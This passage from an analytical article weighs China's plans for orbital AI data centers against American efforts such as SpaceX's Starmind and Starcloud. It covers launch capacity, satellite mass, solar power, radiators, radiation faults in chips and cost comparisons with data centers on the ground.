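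The target of 100 satellites by 2028 is much more realistic. Reaching it takes ten more launches of eight satellites each, and ADA Space already has orders for 114 satellites.

### Recovering a rocket and reusing it

China recovered the first stages of two rockets in the summer of 2026. On July 10 a state-built Long March 10B came down into a net on a platform at sea. On August 19 LandSpace landed the first stage of a Zhuque-3 on legs, eight months after its first attempt ended in an explosion on the landing pad, according to Scientific American (2026).

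Neither stage had flown again by December 6, according to Nexithon Technologies' *China Recovered Two Rockets in 40 Days* (2026). Landing a stage is mostly a guidance problem, but to reuse one, engineers have to inspect it, repair the damage and test the engines again, all faster and more cheaply than a factory can build a new stage. On November 20, LandSpace finished requalifying all nine engines from its recovered stage, which it had planned to relaunch in the last quarter of 2026. *Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch* (Wall, 2026) reported that the Long March 10B stage was also due to fly again by the end of the year.

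The American company SpaceX has launched almost all of its Starlink internet satellites on Falcon 9 rockets, which have reusable first stages. Starlink passed 10,000 active satellites in 2026, according to Scientific American's *China’s long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone*. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from the AI research group Forethought, puts the number launched in 2025 alone at roughly 2,500, about eight times the yearly rate ADA Space needs to launch a thousand satellites in three years. A company with a mature reusable rocket could therefore achieve ADA Space's planned pace, but no Chinese company has such a rocket yet.

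Rules may slow the launch companies too. NSDPI writes that China's licensing requirements cause delays and limit how many launches a company can make.

### The mass of a gigawatt

For the Beijing plan, total mass matters more than the number of satellites. Chenguang-1 weighs about 400 kg and has a maximum power of 6 kilowatts, or 15 watts per kilogram. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt system would weigh about 67,000 tonnes. China's space station, assembled in orbit from three large modules, weighs less than 70 tonnes without visiting spacecraft.

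Larger and lighter designs would do better. In one of Forethought's scenarios, 1,095 launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket put about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit. That is about 270 launches per gigawatt or, at 150 tonnes per launch, about 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt.

The closest Chinese equivalent to Starship is the Long March 9, which should also carry 150 tonnes to low orbit. Forethought expects its first flight between 2030 and 2033. The Beijing plan schedules assembly of its 16 centers for 2031 to 2035. At the same mass per watt, 16 gigawatts would take about 4,400 Long March 9 launches, or more than two a day for five years. A single center would take about 55 launches a year over the same period. These numbers are too low, because the planned orbit is 700 to 800 km up and passes near the poles, and a rocket can carry less there than to an ordinary low orbit.

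The planners are trying to reduce the centers' mass. Chenguang-1's concentrator solar cells and flexible graphene radiator could both save weight, and standard modules would suit mass production. Even if these improvements cut the mass to a quarter, 16 centers would still need more than 200 launches a year of a rocket that does not exist yet.

### Power and heat at a gigawatt

Generating a gigawatt takes about 2.5 square kilometres of solar cells, so Beijing's 16 one-gigawatt centers would need about 40 square kilometres. Cells degrade in orbit. If they lose 2.5 percent of their output a year, as in a cost model that NSDPI uses, each center would need to start with about 2.8 square kilometres to still generate a gigawatt after five years.

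A center would need heavy batteries to keep running at full power, even in an orbit with "almost continuous sunlight." In the weeks when the orbit passes through the Earth's shadow, it may have to run for nearly 20 minutes without sunlight, which takes about 330 megawatt-hours at full power. Good lithium batteries store roughly 200 watt-hours per kilogram, so they would weigh about 1,700 tonnes if they could discharge completely. If they could discharge only 30 percent, the limit BUPT set to protect its satellite's battery, they would weigh about 5,600 tonnes. Slowing the computers during those minutes would be much cheaper, and customers with jobs that can wait might not mind.

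A gigawatt orbital data centre would need less area for radiators than for solar panels. ADA Space's newest cooling system is meant to handle 10 kilowatts. Radiating that much heat at 27 °C takes a two-sided radiator of about 14 square metres, kept edge-on to the Sun. A gigawatt is 100,000 times as much heat and would need 1.4 square kilometres, or 0.7 square kilometres at 77 °C.

The main disagreement is about how much such a radiator would weigh. Forethought estimates that the radiators on the International Space Station reject about 13 watts per kilogram, so rejecting a gigawatt at that rate would take 77,000 tonnes of radiator. Carbon-composite panels that NASA has tested on the ground could reach about 90 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the mass to 11,000 tonnes. Forethought thinks thin carbon-fibre panels at 20 to 40 °C could reach about 175 watts per kilogram, reducing it to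 5,700 tonnes, and concludes that cooling could cost less in orbit than on the ground.

Others are less confident. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026), a briefing on SpaceX's plans, lists heat among the reasons to expect a pilot fleet at most. Forethought also mentions estimates in which radiators make up 60 percent of a system's mass, compared with 8 to 13 percent in its own scenarios. Nobody has flown a radiator that would settle the question. Measurements of Chenguang-1's graphene panel could help if the institute published how much heat the panel gives off per kilogram and how quickly it degrades.

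Pumping the heat around would also be hard. A single cooling loop scaled up from 10 kilowatts, with liquid that warms by 10 °C, would have to move about 24 cubic metres every second, the flow of a small river. A real center would need many modules, each with its own pumps and radiators. The Beijing design consists of modules that dock, which is probably the only practical arrangement.

Docking them creates one very large structure. NSDPI points out that long solar panels bend and oscillate, which makes it harder to steer away from debris, and that one failed subsystem could disable a whole station. A constellation of separate satellites avoids these problems but has to send data over much slower links.

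### Radiation and broken chips

Radiation harms chips in two ways. Over the years, charge builds up in a chip's insulating layers until its transistors no longer switch properly. Engineers measure the total absorbed dose in rads. A single fast particle can also cause an immediate fault by flipping a bit in memory, upsetting a calculation, or causing a latchup, in which current takes an unintended path and can burn out part of the chip.

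Ordinary AI chips tolerate slow radiation damage surprisingly well. Google, which plans its own orbital data center, tested one of its AI chips under radiation in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025). It expected the chip to receive about 150 rads a year in orbit behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium. Most of the chip's functions still worked after 15,000 rads, 20 times the dose of a five-year mission. Beijing's centers would receive a larger dose because they would fly higher than most of the first American designs, but the margin is wide.

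Shielding of that thickness weighs about 27 kg per square metre. It does little against the most energetic particles, so software and spare circuits must handle the sudden faults they cause. Google measured about one silent error, a wrong result that the chip does not report, for every 17 rads. At 150 rads a year, each chip would have about nine such errors a year. If a chip answers one request a second, around one answer in three million would be wrong, which hardly matters for most uses.

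Silent errors matter more in a large center. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw one kilowatt, a one-gigawatt center would run a million chips and produce a silent error about every four seconds. A wrong number during training can spread to the other chips when they combine their results. Google also found that the ordinary processor and memory around the AI chip would each crash or restart about once every three years, so a center with many thousands of host computers would have restarts throughout the day.

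Engineers have several defences. Error-correcting memory usually adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, increasing storage by 12.5 percent, so that it can repair one wrong bit and detect two. "Scrubbing" regularly reads the memory and repairs errors before a second one occurs in the same place. In triple redundancy, three circuits do the same calculation and the system uses the result that at least two agree on. This triples the hardware, so it makes sense only for critical functions. Li and colleagues recommend combining such methods with saving progress regularly and checking the output. They also note that radiation-hardened processors often lag behind commercial ones in speed, efficiency and software, which is why most companies fly commercial chips with added protection.

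Chips also fail for ordinary reasons, and nobody can replace them in orbit. Forethought assumes that 9 percent fail each year, based on a large cluster of AI chips that Meta runs on the ground. After five years the share still working would be

0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62,

so the center would have lost 38 percent of its computing power while its panels and radiators kept working. The rate in space could be lower, because there is no dust or humidity, or higher because of radiation and launch vibration. Starcloud, an American startup, said one of the five graphics processors on its first satellite had stopped responding, according to Particle.news' *Starcloud Plans Late-2026 Mission to Mine Bitcoin in Orbit*. Five chips are too few to estimate a rate.

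### Chinese chips

China has two chip shortages. Its chips for space are not known to be in mass production, and its companies cannot freely buy the best foreign chips for ordinary data centers. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. *Seizing strategic high ground of space computing power* (Chen, Song and Zhang, 2026), a paper in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lists high launch costs and the limited performance of China's high-end chips among the main obstacles.

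These restrictions do more harm in orbit than on the ground. Without the most advanced manufacturing machines, Chinese chipmakers generally produce chips that use more electricity for the same amount of computing. Operators on the ground can make up for this with cheap power, but in orbit every extra watt requires more solar cells, larger radiators and more launch mass. NSDPI cites an estimate that orbital data centers are up to 250 percent more sensitive to energy efficiency than centers on the ground. A chip that uses twice the power for the same work would roughly double the size of the satellite carrying it.

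American companies may soon pull further ahead. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia presented Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin AI platform redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). It is meant for SpaceX's satellites and potentially for other AI spacecraft (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Chinese companies are unlikely to get permission to buy it.

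Several Chinese companies and both of Beijing's new research bodies are working on domestic alternatives. A modest chip is enough for processing images. The chip shortage is a bigger problem for gigawatt centers, which would have to compete on price with centers on the ground that use the best chips.

### The cost compared with the ground

The launch price makes the largest difference in most cost studies. The table shows the cost of a one-gigawatt data center over five years in two studies from May 2026:

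| Study | Launch price per kg | In orbit | On the ground | Includes chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSDPI | $1,600 | $135.6 billion | $16.6 billion | No |
| NSDPI, optimistic case | $30 | $15.4 billion | $16.6 billion | No |
| Forethought | $250 | $48.2 billion | $37.6 billion | Yes, $25.6 billion |
| Forethought | $100 | $35.0 billion | $37.6 billion | Yes, $25.6 billion |
| Forethought | $50 | $30.3 billion | $37.6 billion | Yes, $25.6 billion |

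NSDPI takes its figures from a model by the engineer Andrew McCalip. It describes $1,600 per kilogram as the expected price of a fully reusable Starship, but Forethought gives about $1,500 as today's price and expects $50 to $100 with full reuse, so the first row is better read as an estimate at current prices. That estimate also assumes the satellites are in sunlight only 60 percent of the time. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the total might fall to about $80 billion, still almost five times the cost on the ground.

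In NSDPI's model, cheaper launches alone would not close the cost gap. Even if launches cost $1 per kilogram, the center would still cost $58.9 billion, because satellites like today's Starlinks cost $22 per watt to build. The optimistic case also requires satellites that cost less than half as much per watt and produce nearly three times as much power per kilogram.

Forethought's result is more favourable partly because it assumes cheaper and lighter hardware. Excluding chips, its data center would cost $22.6 billion in orbit, at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, and $12 billion on the ground. The study includes 38 percent extra equipment to make up for failed chips.

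Canales reviewed four independent cost models, which put computing in orbit at about one and a half to more than three times the cost on the ground. He used to work for Viasat, which formally opposed SpaceX's application, but his range is less pessimistic than NSDPI's main case.

Ground costs also vary. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives $10 to $40 per watt for the buildings, power supply and cooling of an AI data center, so orbit could become competitive with expensive sites long before cheap ones. A gigawatt in orbit might also do less useful work than a gigawatt on the ground. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) treats communication between satellites, along with launch and cooling, as one of the main differences from a ground center.

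Chinese companies start from a higher launch price. In December 2025 a Chinese rocket company, apparently LandSpace, told CGTN (2025) that rapid reuse, ideally with three launches a month, could bring its costs down toward $3,000 per kilogram. At that price and 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, the launches alone would cost about $123 billion per gigawatt. If Orbital Chenguang spent all $8.4 billion of its credit lines on launches, it could put about 70 megawatts in orbit, but it would have no credit left to pay for the hardware.

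Reusing only the first stage may not be enough. The launch cost per kilogram is roughly

(*B*/*n* + *S*/*m* + *F*) / *L*,

where *B* and *S* are the costs of building the first and upper stages, *n* and *m* the number of times each flies, *F* the other costs of a flight and *L* the payload. Forethought assumes $60 million for Starship's first stage, $30 million for its upper stage and $5 million for other costs. If the first stage flies ten times and the upper stage once, each flight costs $41 million, or about $228 per kilogram. If both fly ten times, the cost falls to about $93. The two stages that China recovered in 2026 were both first stages.

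The Beijing institute nevertheless wants to bring the cost of computing in orbit close to the cost on the ground between 2028 and 2030. That is before or around the first flight of the Long March 9, and before the plan schedules mass production. The cost target is probably the least realistic in the plan, unless electricity or land for data centers in China becomes much more expensive.

### What the satellites are for

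How serious these obstacles are depends on what the satellites are meant to do, and Chinese planners disagree about that. Wang Jian, the director of Zhejiang Lab, says the aim is to make full use of data from space, not simply to move ground data centers into orbit, according to Tianjiangshuo's *China's Space Computing Push*. Chen, Song and Zhang also argue that the main value lies in serving places without network coverage, handling data that is hard to send down, and doing tasks where minutes matter, rather than in replacing ground centers.

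Orbital Chenguang and the Astro-future Institute want large-scale AI computing for users on the ground. Wang's view overlaps slightly with theirs. He expects that a constellation of about 1,000 satellites could become comparable to data centers on the ground, but he treats that as a result of scale, not the reason to build.

The case for the Beijing approach depends on a future shortage of electricity. Tianjiangshuo cites forecasts that the electricity use of China's data centers will grow by about 20 percent a year from 2024 to 2030, which would triple it. But NSDPI cites a March 2025 report that only 20 to 30 percent of China's data center capacity was in use. That figure may be out of date after a year and a half of rapid growth in AI, and the idle centers may be old or badly located. Still, it suggests that China was not short of data center space when its orbital programmes began.

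Wang's argument about unused satellite data would be a good reason to build the Three-Body constellation even if every ground data center were half empty. NSDPI's conclusion that the constellation mainly serves military and diplomatic goals therefore does not follow from the idle capacity.

Critics question whether the satellites in orbit should be called data centers. The trade publication DCD ran the headline *Orbital data centers? Or just distributed LEO compute?* (LEO is low Earth orbit). Most of China's satellites fit the second description. Chenguang-1 and Libra have computers more like data-center servers, but each is still a single machine.

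Modest systems are enough for processing data from space, because that work needs only a few kilowatts per satellite, which Chinese companies can already supply and cool. But an orbital data center that rents out computing to people on the ground has to be cheaper or more readily available than data centers on the ground, and it has to be very large to add much to the available computing capacity.

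Researchers also disagree about which AI work would suit a large center. NSDPI expects training to come first because it doesn't require immediate responses. Forethought expects inference to come first because today's links between satellites are too slow for large training runs. Forethought's argument is stronger for constellations, and ADA Space's training run does not weaken it because that run used a single satellite. The Beijing design would allow docked modules to exchange data by cable, but it would first require assembling a structure far larger than any in orbit today.

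### The American projects

SpaceX has the largest plan. It applied on January 30, 2026, to launch up to one million data center satellites, according to a notice by the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator. The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, on November 25 (AFP, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). The full system would have 120 gigawatts of power, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). That is about 120 kilowatts per satellite.

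Like China's large filings, SpaceX's permission is a poor guide to how many satellites it will launch. SpaceX has to launch only one satellite by November 2033 to meet its first deadline. The FCC has so far accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 km, but SpaceX wants to put nearly all of them higher.

Starcloud has flown one 60 kg satellite. Its second, with about 8 kilowatts of power, is due to launch in January 2027, delayed from late 2026. SpaceNews' *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network* puts the second satellite's power at around 100 times that of the first. The first therefore had roughly 80 watts and could probably run its Nvidia H100 chip at full speed only in short bursts. A 200-kilowatt satellite is to follow on Starship, and SiliconANGLE reports that the company plans another generation after that.

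Forethought reports that Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, is also planning a constellation of computing satellites, though none are known to have launched. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket carries 45 tonnes to low orbit, and the company first landed a New Glenn booster in November 2025.

| Company | Computing satellites flown | Power per satellite | Launch capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA Space | 20 for Star Compute, plus 3 older ones | About 10 kW for Libra, judging by its cooling system | Buys launches; China made 92 in 2025 |
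| Orbital Chenguang | 1 | 6 kW maximum | Buys launches |
| SpaceX | None known for Starmind | About 120 kW planned | About 165 Falcon 9 launches in 2025; Starship has reached orbit twice |
| Starcloud | 1 | About 80 W flown, 8 kW due in January 2027, 200 kW planned | Buys launches from SpaceX |
| Blue Origin | None known | — | New Glenn, 45 tonnes per launch |

In early December 2026, Chinese companies led in the number of computing satellites in orbit and in the power of the largest ones. The United States was well ahead in launch capacity, which matters more at the scale both countries have announced. In 2025, SpaceX's Falcon 9 made almost twice as many launches as all of China's rockets combined.

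Even SpaceX is far from its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which it says will take thousands of Starship launches annually. According to Canales, US authorities have approved or cleared about 145 a year. Forethought estimates that 145 launches could carry about half a gigawatt. Beijing plans to build 16 centers of about one gigawatt each, and launching just one would take about two years at that rate.
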